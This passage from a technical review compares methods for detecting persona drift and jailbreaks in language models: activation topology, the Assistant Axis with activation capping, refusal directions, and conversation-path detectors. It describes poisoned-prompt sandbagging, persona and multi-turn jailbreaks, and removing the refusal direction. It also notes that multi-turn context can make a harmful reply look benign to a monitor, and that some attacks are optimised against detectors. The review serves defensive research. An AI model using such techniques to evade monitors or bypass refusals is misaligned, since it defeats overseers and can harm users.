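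Mistral fitted the pattern only in its early layers. From layer 16 onwards, loops formed earlier when the model was underperforming (by 14.6 units at the last layer), and the number of loops hardly differed. Mistral is therefore a substantial exception to the consistent signature that the paper describes across both kinds of attack. This matters for persona drift because drift, like the password, changes how a model behaves rather than adding a foreign instruction to its input.

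Fay and colleagues also tested prompt injections from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade a defence based on activations. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attacked one had 4, and the median loop formed at 69 in the clean cloud and 85 in the attacked one. The H0 result was mixed, as the median death rose under attack but the mean fell. The comparison is also flawed because the clean barcode had 64 H0 bars and the attacked one had 50, so the attacked cloud must have contained fewer distinct points, and a smaller cloud usually has fewer loops anyway.

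If the signature extended to multi-turn jailbreaks, then at turn 10, for example, the states of many attacked conversations would lie further apart and form fewer loops than those of benign conversations. This is an extrapolation, because each attack in these data is contained in a single prompt, and a gradual jailbreak might change the shape slowly or only at the end.

### From one layer to the next

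In their second analysis, Fay and colleagues compute each barcode from only one prompt. They take the last token's hidden states at two successive layers and plot each neuron (one coordinate of the hidden state) as a point in a plane. If neuron i has value v_i at one layer and v′_i at the next, its point is (v_i, v′_i), so a state with 4,096 coordinates gives 4,096 points.

Because each layer only adds to the state it receives, most neurons change little and their points lie close to the diagonal v = v′. Neurons that change more lie off the diagonal, and their points can form loops around gaps. The total length of the H1 bars measures how complicated the step between the two layers is. The plane has only two dimensions, so it avoids the high-dimensional noise that makes other activation clouds hard to read.

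Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, after rescaling the values so that differences in size could not explain the result. In the early layers of Mistral 7B, clean prompts had the greater total loop length. In deeper layers, their total fell while the total for poisoned prompts rose, and the two diverged clearly around layer 12. This result is compatible with the finding of fewer loops under attack, because that analysis treated each prompt as a point, while this one treats each neuron as a point.

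As a control, they randomly permuted the neurons. This keeps the same values at each layer but pairs each neuron's value with a different neuron's value at the next layer. The difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared, so the difference depends on how particular neurons change from one layer to the next. It also faded when they compared layers ten apart instead of adjacent ones.

The crossover was less general. In Llama 3 8B, poisoned prompts overtook clean ones only around layer 15 or later, and in Phi-3-mini they never did. A way to find the informative layers without labels did generalize. In all three models, the layers where total loop length varied most across all prompts tended to be those where clean and poisoned prompts differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.50 in Phi-3-mini, 0.78 in Mistral and 0.93 in Llama 3.

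This analysis lacks one of topology's main attractions, which is that results don't depend on the coordinates a model happens to use. Rotating a model's hidden space preserves every distance between hidden states, but it mixes the neurons and so changes this plot. Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable.

The method has a practical advantage for conversations because it produces thousands of points at every turn, while a cloud with one state per turn may have only 15 in total. A researcher could compute a barcode for each turn and follow the values in order, which would avoid the shortage of points and preserve the order of the turns.

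### Attention maps under attack

Topology can also describe a model's attention weights, with the tokens of one prompt as the points. The distance between two tokens is usually 1 minus the attention weight, so they are close if one attends strongly to the other. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) uses this distance to look for made-up answers.

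*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, applied this idea to attacks on six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2, with 20 to 50 samples per condition. One attack put text before a review to make the model underperform, and the other put an instruction before a programming task to override the model's original instructions. Under both attacks, the loops bunched more tightly together in the barcodes. With the underperformance text, the loops were also shorter-lived, and the number present at once had a higher peak, which occurred at a smaller scale.

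The underperformance results are the opposite of what Fay and colleagues found under prompt injection, which was fewer, later and longer-lived loops. Tsai and colleagues nevertheless use the same name, "topological compression", and present their results as agreeing with Fay and colleagues. The two studies need not conflict, because a cloud of tokens linked by attention is a very different object from a cloud of prompts, but the shared name makes the evidence look more uniform than it is.

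Prompt length could explain the attention result more simply. The underperformance text makes a prompt longer, which adds points to the cloud. It also lowers the average attention weight, because each token's weights sum to 1. Either change could alter the loops even if the added text were harmless.

The reported scales are also puzzling. In BERT, many loops formed at a distance of about 0.01. If distance is 1 minus attention, the attention between every neighbouring pair in such a loop would have to be about as strong as the strongest in the prompt. One of the paper's two descriptions of the calculation omits the subtraction. If the software did too, weakly connected tokens would count as close, and "earlier" loops would mean nearly the opposite of what they would mean with the subtraction. Until someone repeats the experiment with prompts of equal length and a clearly defined distance,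 it adds little support to the case for topology.

### What a loop stands for

Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret the loops they find. They can report that poisoned prompts form fewer loops, but not which prompts make up a particular loop or what those prompts have in common. Tsai and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own work. A probe for harmful requests is easier to interpret because its label gives it a meaning from the start. Fay and colleagues also computed only H0 and H1, so they would have missed any difference in cavities.

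A method from outside language modelling could help interpret the loops that persistent homology finds. In *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, Grande and Meilă (2026) start with such a loop and a list of candidate variables that run in a cycle, such as an angle or a phase. Their algorithm calculates how many full cycles each variable completes along the loop. A variable that goes up and comes back down without completing a cycle doesn't explain the loop. If several candidates explain it, the algorithm selects the one that varies most smoothly over the data.

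They tested the method on synthetic data, simulated molecules and recordings of brain cells that track the direction of an animal's head, where the relevant angles are known. For a dialogue, a researcher would first have to propose candidate angles or phases. Position in a recurring cycle of subjects is one possibility, but persona drift has no obvious candidate.

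## The case that a few directions are enough to follow a conversation

Persona drift has an obvious direction, from the default assistant towards other characters, though it may have no obvious angle or phase. If that direction exists in a model's hidden states, one weighted sum per turn measures how far a conversation has moved along it. Pushing the states along it tests whether it affects what the model writes. Lu and colleagues tried both. They also recorded hidden states turn by turn, which the topological studies so far have not done.

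### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies, or rollouts, per role. One question asked how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which a tactful character and a bitter one would answer differently. Another 1,200 replies came from the default assistant, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

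A model doesn't always play the role it is given, so a second language model sorted each role's replies into fully in character, partly in character and not in character. Lu and colleagues computed a role vector for each of the first two groups that had at least ten replies, by averaging the hidden states over all the reply tokens in the group, usually at a middle layer. Some roles had enough replies in both groups to produce two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463.

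PCA on the role vectors then showed that 4 components accounted for 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, while Qwen needed 8 and Llama 19. These numbers are small for spaces with thousands of coordinates, but averaging over hundreds of replies had already removed most of the variation in wording and subject. The result therefore describes how the roles differ on average, and individual replies may vary in many more directions.

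The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the nearest edge on this component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine. Those nine are harder to interpret and less consistent across models. Gemma's third component, for example, has almost nothing in common with the third component of the other two models.

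The Assistant Axis itself doesn't need PCA. It is a difference between two averages:

a = (mean default state) − (mean of the fully in-character role vectors).

Dividing the vector a by its length gives a vector v of length 1, and the position of a state h on the axis is the projection p = v·h. A higher p means the state is closer to the default assistant. The projection is a linear probe with weights v, but fitting it required no labeled examples of drift.

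The axis and the first component point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle one. Lu and colleagues recommend using the axis, which is a difference of averages, because the first component won't mean the same thing in every model. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component.

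The direction is also easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs.

Much of the axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the same replies to the base version of Gemma, which has not had that training, and found a first component with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original first component. They also steered base models along the axis as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose.

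Steering the chat models gave the best evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally play while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on the role completely. As a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but after steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a villainous character.

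### How conversations move along the axis

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user, so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. Each of the four subject areas had 100 conversations, based on five invented users with 20 topics each. Each of the three models being tested talked with each of the three playing the user, for about 3,600 conversations in total.

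Coding and writing conversations drifted only slightly, while therapy and philosophy conversations ended much lower on the axis. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, which is strong evidence that the subject of a conversation affects how far the model drifts. However, Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

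Lu and colleagues also grouped the user messages that preceded the highest and lowest projections. Requests for limited tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the default. Projections were low after emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a specific voice. The latest user message predicted a reply's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so the term "drift" may overstate the momentum from one turn to the next.

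The curves are averages, so they may not show how individual conversations behave. Suppose the projections for ten conversations each drop from 10 to 0 in a single turn, with a different conversation dropping at each of ten successive turns. The average falls by 1 per turn, just as it would if every projection fell by 1 per turn. Plotting the individual projections would distinguish the two cases without any topology. The later points also include only the conversations that lasted that long, so a curve could bend because some conversations ended early.

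In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's projection began far from the default. Questions about the character's background lowered the projection, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it. Once the projection had returned to the assistant's range, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. Unlike a barcode, the projection shows immediately that Qwen recovered rather than drifted.

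Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a low projection is followed by more harmful replies. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 first turns, and followed each with each of 440 harmful questions in separate conversations. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers (the correlation squared). First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so the projection is better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones.

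The correlation alone doesn't show that position causes harmful answers. The instruction to play a demon, for example, could lower the projection in the first turn and separately encourage a harmful answer in the second. To test for causation, an experimenter has to change the projection while keeping the prompts the same.

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every state, including states that are already close to the default assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted a lighter intervention, which they call activation capping. It sets a threshold τ and changes only the states whose projection is below it:

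h ← h − v·min(p − τ, 0).

If p is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the state does not change. If p is lower, p − τ is negative, so subtracting (p − τ)v adds τ − p units of v. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through both cases and shows that the new projection in the second case is exactly τ.

Suppose v = (1, 0), the threshold is 5 and a state is (2, −3). Its projection onto v is 2, so capping adds 3 units along v and moves the state to (5, −3). A state at (6, −3) does not change. Ordinary steering with a strength of 3 would also move the first state to (5, −3), but it would move the second to (9, −3).

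The name is slightly misleading, because a cap normally sets a maximum and Lu and colleagues set a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies similar methods to models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, calls an upper limit a "cap" and a lower limit a "floor".

Unlike ordinary steering, capping can also change a barcode. When it raises projections of 2 and 4 to 5, the two states no longer differ along the axis. A researcher comparing the barcodes of a capped and an uncapped model would have to allow for this before concluding that the model itself had reorganised its states.

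To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues looked at the projections of 912,000 replies, from both the default assistant and other characters. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the projections fall below, gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. It is also close to the average for default replies, so many tokens in ordinary replies probably fall below it, and capping may intervene more often than its description suggests. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model.

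The researchers tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives a reduction of roughly 50 percent in its summary.

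Either figure is a large effect for a change along one direction per layer, but many of the jailbreaks still worked. Without intervention, 65.3 to 88.5 percent succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60 percent reduction leaves about 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

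More importantly for persona drift, each of these jailbreaks consisted of a system prompt and a single question. The evidence for capping over a whole conversation comes from a handful of case studies, in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had come to endorse a user's belief that they were uncovering AI sentience, and with capping it responded more cautiously. In two others, Qwen and Llama had each encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people, but with capping both suggested contact with others. These results are encouraging, but they don't give a success rate, and a real user might have written different messages in response to the capped replies.

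### Persona vectors and the refusal direction

The Assistant Axis extends an earlier method, persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for single traits such as sycophancy. As Lambert describes it, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of replies, and it works as a steering vector for the trait. Projecting the hidden state at the last token of the prompt onto this vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, so a developer could check each new user message in a dialogue for signs of drift before the model answers. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to find training examples that would shift a model's character, and to prevent such shifts during training.

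The best-known single direction is older and concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a difference between average states, as in the other methods. They then removed this direction from the hidden states at every layer and token. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now complied with many of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The result persuaded many researchers that a complicated behaviour could depend on a single direction.

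Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *Minionese* also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because a request was unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

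This last result supports the view that a few directions are enough, though it contradicts the claim that there is only one. The 11 directions are geometrically distinct, but the differences between them had little effect on how often the models refused and seem to affect mainly the style of the refusal. Similarly, a study of the shape of activation clouds could find a real topological difference between two sets of states that has little effect on the model's behavior.

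### When a harmful reply looks benign

Multi-turn jailbreaks are a harder test because a direction fitted to single messages may give the wrong reading when harm builds up over several turns. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five successful attacks on two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: the standard chat model and one with extra training to interrupt harmful output.

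They kept the words of the final, harmful reply fixed and varied the context before it, giving the model only the last turn, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. Any change in the reply's hidden states therefore had to come from the context.

To measure the change, they trained a classifier on the hidden states of ordinary single-turn exchanges, 2,400 benign and 2,400 harmful. They then measured what share of the final reply's tokens it classed as harmful. The share tended to fall as they included more turns of the conversation, and in four of the five conversations it dropped sharply when they added the second-to-last turn. With the whole conversation in context, the hidden states of the harmful reply were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

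A monitor built this way would become less likely to flag a conversation just as the model produced the forbidden content. The classifier was a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries, so linearity isn't the problem. It labelled more than 99 percent of single-turn test tokens correctly and still failed on the jailbreaks. That accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test data seem to have been split by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both sets. The more likely problem is that single-turn examples are poor training data for a multi-turn monitor. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and benign conversations were easier to tell apart when a model had the full history, so the information seems to be present in the hidden states.

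Bullwinkel and colleagues tested which part of the context mattered. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content consistently raised the share of tokens classed as harmful. Hiding the model's own earlier replies raised it in some conversations but made little difference in others. Presenting the whole history as a single user message hardly changed the result, but Husieva and Alvarez found that merging the turns this way usually made harmful and benign conversations harder to distinguish. The two studies used different models and analyzed the states to answer different questions, so it is still unclear how much the division into turns matters.

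Five conversations are too few to establish a general pattern, and all five were successful attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not include an unrelated conversation of the same length among the contexts they compared, so some of the shift towards "benign" might come from having any long conversation in context. They acknowledge that their classifier may be responding to some other difference between its training data and the jailbreaks, rather than to the model's representation of harmfulness.

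### What a few directions leave out

Lu and colleagues found that their persona components explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in hidden states, depending on the model, across 18,777 replies to messages from a public collection of real chats. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. The Assistant Axis is only one direction within the space of these components, so it must explain a smaller share of the variance.

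If they are right, leaving out most of the variance helps, because a distance or barcode computed from the whole state would mostly reflect the conversation's topic. But variance is a poor guide to importance, since a direction that accounts for 1 percent of it could still determine whether a model refuses. Nobody has shown that the 66 to 81 percent of variance left out contains nothing relevant to drift.

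A single axis fails most clearly with the roles of angel and demon. Lu and colleagues found that the two roles lie about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Suppose the default state is (5, 0), the angel is (1, 3) and the demon is (1, −3). The average of the two roles is (1, 0), so the axis runs along the first coordinate and both roles have a projection of 1. Capping with a threshold of 5 would move them to (5, 3) and (5, −3), leaving the difference between them unchanged. Real models must differ somewhat from this example, since capping did reduce harmful answers.

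Supporters of this view can reply that adding a second direction, such as a persona vector for malice, would fix this, and that a handful of such numbers is still far simpler than a barcode. There is some evidence that directions combine well. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors, one for each end of five broad personality dimensions. Vectors from different dimensions were nearly at right angles. For nine of the ten, the measured trait changed almost exactly in proportion to steering strength.

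Whether to use directions or topology therefore depends mostly on what researchers know beforehand. If they suspect malice, they can build a vector for it in an afternoon and track it for as long as the vector keeps its meaning, but they can't build one without knowing what kind of change to expect. Persistent homology in principle needs no such guess, but it would give the angel and the demon the same barcode if their activation clouds had the same shape in different places. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that one linear direction captures everything about the assistant, and say that the model may represent some of it nonlinearly.

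Another limit is that the direction varies by language. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and it tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise can't explain the Swahili result, because two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886.

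The effect on steering was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages with a jailbreak that assigns the model a harmful character. The rate of harmful answers was only 2.1 percentage points higher when they steered away from the assistant end along a language's own axis than when they used the English axis.

Thresholds transferred badly between languages, however. English was the only language whose default state lay above the English threshold for capping, so capping would alter the model's normal behaviour in the other 30 languages. The same problem affects monitoring. If a user switched from English to Swahili halfway through a conversation, the projection on the English axis would probably fall even if the model were still behaving as an ordinary assistant.

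## The case for ordinary distances along the conversation's path

A threshold on the Assistant Axis can mislead when a user merely switches language. One response is to apply ordinary geometry to the whole hidden state without choosing a direction in advance, for example by measuring the state's distance from a reference region such as the states of ordinary replies. On this view, ordinary distances are enough to find whatever a single weighted sum may well miss. Many of these measurements also depend on the order of the turns, which a barcode ignores.

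### Measuring a five-turn path

Let h₁, …, h_N be the states of a conversation, one per turn, and let v_t = h_t − h_(t−1) be the step into turn t. The basic measurements are:

- step length: ‖v_t‖, the Euclidean distance between two consecutive states
- path length: L = ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N‖
- displacement: D = ‖h_N − h₁‖
- directness: D / L, which is 1 for a straight path and 0 for one that ends where it began
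- turning: κ_t = (v_t · v_(t−1)) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t−1)‖)
- spread of the first k states around their mean m: V_k = (‖h₁ − m‖² + … + ‖h_k − m‖²) / (k − 1)

Liang and colleagues call κ "temporal curvature", although higher values mean a straighter path. κ is 1 when a step continues in the same direction as the last, 0 when it turns at a right angle and −1 when it reverses. They also fit a straight line to V₂, V₃ and so on, and call its slope the variance slope.

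A reference region has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much its points vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a state to the region is

d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This distance is large for a move in a particular direction if the reference points vary little in that direction. The table applies these formulas to an invented path. The reference region is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second.

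| Turn | State | Step length | Turning κ | Spread so far | d² to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (4, 5) | 5 | 0 | 9.92 | 29 |
| 5 | (4, 3) | 2 | −1 | 8.5 | 13 |

The path length is 11, the displacement is 5, the directness is 0.45 and the variance slope is 2.54. The table shows a jump at turn 4 and a partial return at turn 5. The barcode of the same five points has no loop and four finite H0 bars, three of length 2 and one of length 3. It therefore doesn't show when the jump happened or that the conversation then turned back.

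Like barcodes, the path's length, displacement and average turning stay the same when the path is reversed, so they can't distinguish drift from recovery, but the distance to the reference region can. Whole-state distances also reflect everything else that changes between turns, so a long step may only mean that the user changed the subject.

### Tasks that succeed and tasks that fail

Liang and colleagues measured turning and spread in real hidden states across turns. Their models worked on mathematics, programming and simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and each task had a known right answer. In all six combinations of task and model, successful attempts had a higher average κ than failed ones, by 0.03 to 0.15. Successful attempts also had a higher variance slope in all six, and that difference was statistically significant in all but the two airline comparisons. They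 conclude that a failing model tends to reverse direction and to settle too early in a narrow region.

κ was negative in most combinations, but it would be negative even if each state were drawn independently from the same cloud. If the cloud's total variance is s², the average dot product of two consecutive steps is −s², because the state between them ends one step and starts the next. The average squared step length is 2s², so κ is about −0.5. More generally, if each state keeps a share φ of the previous state's deviation from the mean, κ is about −(1 − φ)/2. A value between −0.5 and 0 therefore suggests that part of this deviation carries over from turn to turn, and the higher values in successful attempts could mean that more of it does.

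Failed attempts were also longer, because of retries and stalls. To address this, Liang and colleagues take one state per turn, but attempts still differ in their number of turns, so averages over a whole attempt may reflect its length. Comparisons at the same turn number, which they show for mathematics, are safer.

The agents' actions also differed between successful and failed attempts. In the airline tasks, 29.2 percent of three-action windows in successful attempts included a transfer to a human, compared with 7.5 percent in failed ones. To allow for this, the researchers compared windows with the same sequence of actions. The geometry distinguished success from failure best when the model was giving information and hardly at all when it was looking something up.

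Using the measurements to decide when a model should reason longer raised success on the customer-service tasks from 24.1 to 39.6 percent and cut token use by 11.2 percent. No topological study of dialogue has yet shown a comparable practical result.

### Regions where conversations settle

If conversations keep ending in the same region, distance to that region is an obvious measure to track. Ko and Geiping looked for such regions in 20-turn debates, using text embeddings, not hidden states, so the regions describe what models write. In "self-play", a model debated a copy of itself, and its final replies tended to land in a region characteristic of that model. The regions were similar when they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and when they replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones. They call the regions "attractor-like", after attractors, the states towards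 which a physical system settles.

To measure how separate the regions are, they use a basin separation score. For model A, it is the mean squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model B, divided by W_A, the mean squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula can be rewritten as

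S(A) = 1 + (W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / W_A,

where μ_A and μ_B are the centres. The score therefore exceeds 1 whenever the endpoints vary at all, and two identical regions score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Even a high score isn't conclusive, because a compact region inside a much wider one also gets one. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions exist.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same text embedding and a similar score on its own dialogues. For most models, the dialogues differed little from one another, but for GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3, each dialogue took a different path.

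When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6 percent closer together than the same models' self-play endpoints. The figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping measure how far A moves towards its partner with

α = ((m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A)) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²,

where s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints on the same topic and m is A's endpoint in the mixed debate. If α is 0, A has not moved towards B, and if it is 1, A has moved the full distance. Averaged by model, α was lowest for Claude Haiku (0.266) and highest for GPT-4.1 nano (0.665), so Haiku seems to influence its partners more than they influence it.

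Chance can also produce a substantial α. If s_A, s_B and m were three independent draws from one region, α would average about 0.5, because s_A appears in both factors of the numerator. Sideways movement would be about 0.87 times the distance between the self-play endpoints. The reported averages for this ratio are 0.73 to 0.89, so they don't establish that models influence each other in more than one direction. A model whose dialogues vary a lot will also look easily influenced, and GPT-4.1 nano may be such a model.

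The contraction is harder to explain this way, because random draws would show about zero contraction. There is also behavioural evidence. Haiku comments on the conversation itself more than the other models do, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, describe a different kind of settling. Their path also runs over turns, but each point is a single number. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's probabilities for its next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference:

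D_t = Σ q_t(y) ln(q_t(y) / p_t(y)),

where q_t(y) is the model's probability for output y and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. In a rewriting task with increasingly conflicting instructions, and in customer-service dialogues where the model played the customer, the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. Reminding the simulated customer of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent.

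To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues propose a restoring force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium. They fit

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + bD_t

and treat a negative b as evidence of the force. The equilibrium is then −a/b. But if every D_t were independent noise around a fixed mean, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1. Three of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.05, just where independent noise would put them. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a slope of −2.44. Deviations from equilibrium would then change sign and grow by 44 percent each turn, the opposite of settling.

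The rewriting task had only eight turns, so the slopes are probably imprecise. The data support the claim that divergence stays bounded over short conversations, but they don't show that anything pulls it back. A divergence that started high and stayed there would also count as level.

### Detecting jailbreaks from a path

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tested whether the shape of a conversation gives early warning of a multi-turn jailbreak. They treated the conversation as a path in which each point encodes the text of a message, with two messages per turn. They used two encodings, word counts and a 4,096-number embedding. The path's features include length, displacement, directness and several statistics from time-series analysis. An earlier paper, *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), similarly used the average and largest distances between consecutive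 turns.

Researchers generated 7,525 attacks on four models with Crescendo, which escalates gradually towards a forbidden request. Classifiers using the path features separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

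Nearly all of that performance came from differences in conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of attacks that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that judges content, scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four.

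These figures support early prediction only in a limited sense. All the conversations were attacks, so the classifier predicts whether an attack will succeed, not whether an innocent-looking conversation is an attack. The comparison also leaves out about seven in eight successful attacks, because they ended before turn six. Even with all six turns, only about 30 percent of the attacks the classifier flagged as successful actually succeeded.

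One of their features, "circularity", is the standard deviation of the points' distances from their centre, divided by the mean distance. They describe it as a tendency to revisit regions, which seems relevant to topology, but it is zero both for a perfect octagon and for points scattered anywhere on a sphere. Circularity did not help reliably in any version of the length-matched experiment, but since it does not distinguish a loop from scattered points on a sphere, that result is almost no evidence about loops.

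*TrajGuard* does use hidden states, but its path runs over the tokens of a single reply. It builds one region from 8,000 benign instructions and another from 10,000 malicious ones, then computes

r = d²(benign) − d²(harmful)

at each token in eight layers. A positive r means the state is closer to the harmful region. The method averages r over short windows and across layers, and if the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three consecutive steps, a language model reads the text and decides whether to stop the reply. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the state often still lay in the benign region. It moved towards the harmful one as the reply progressed, although Llama 2 took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold.

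Comparing distances to two regions is equivalent to using a linear probe when the regions have the same covariance. Suppose the reference region in the five-turn example is benign, and a harmful region with the same covariance has its centre at (4, 6). The squared terms cancel, so r = 2x + 12y − 40, where x and y are the two coordinates. The values of r at the five turns are −40, −36, −32, 28 and 4. *TrajGuard* estimates a separate covariance for each region, so its boundary can curve, but any advantage over a linear probe must come from that difference in covariance or from averaging over time.

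Across 12 attacks and four models, the defence cut the average success rate from about 65 percent to 5 percent. For ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, the rate fell from between 68 and 85 percent to between 5 and 14 percent. However, much of the precision comes from the language model that reads the text. Without it, the false positive rate on benign prompts rose from 1.0 to 18.4 percent. The geometric part is mainly a low-compute way to decide when a closer look is worthwhile.

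In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a new prompt from layer to layer. At each layer, they sort 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and record the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. A prompt surrounded by benign ones has a low average at every layer, while a jailbreak's average tends to rise and fall because the jailbreak resembles malicious prompts at some layers and benign ones at others. An anomaly detector trained only on benign prompts flags unusual sequences of these averages.

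Ranks don't change if every distance at a layer doubles, so they avoid the sensitivity to scale that affects raw distances. The rank-based method detected 95 percent of jailbreaks while flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts and 2 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words. When attackers optimised their prompts against the detector, it still caught 76 percent on Llama 2 and 85 percent on Vicuna. Under attacks designed for it, a detector based on a refusal direction caught 4 percent on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. Part of that advantage may come from ranks being hard to optimise against. They change in jumps, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack a smooth approximation.

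Both hidden-state detectors could run at every turn of a dialogue, but neither measures how the hidden state moves from one turn to the next. Their reference regions also come from single prompts, so distance to those regions could fail on multi-turn jailbreaks, as the single-turn classifier of Bullwinkel and colleagues did.

### How much the path remembers

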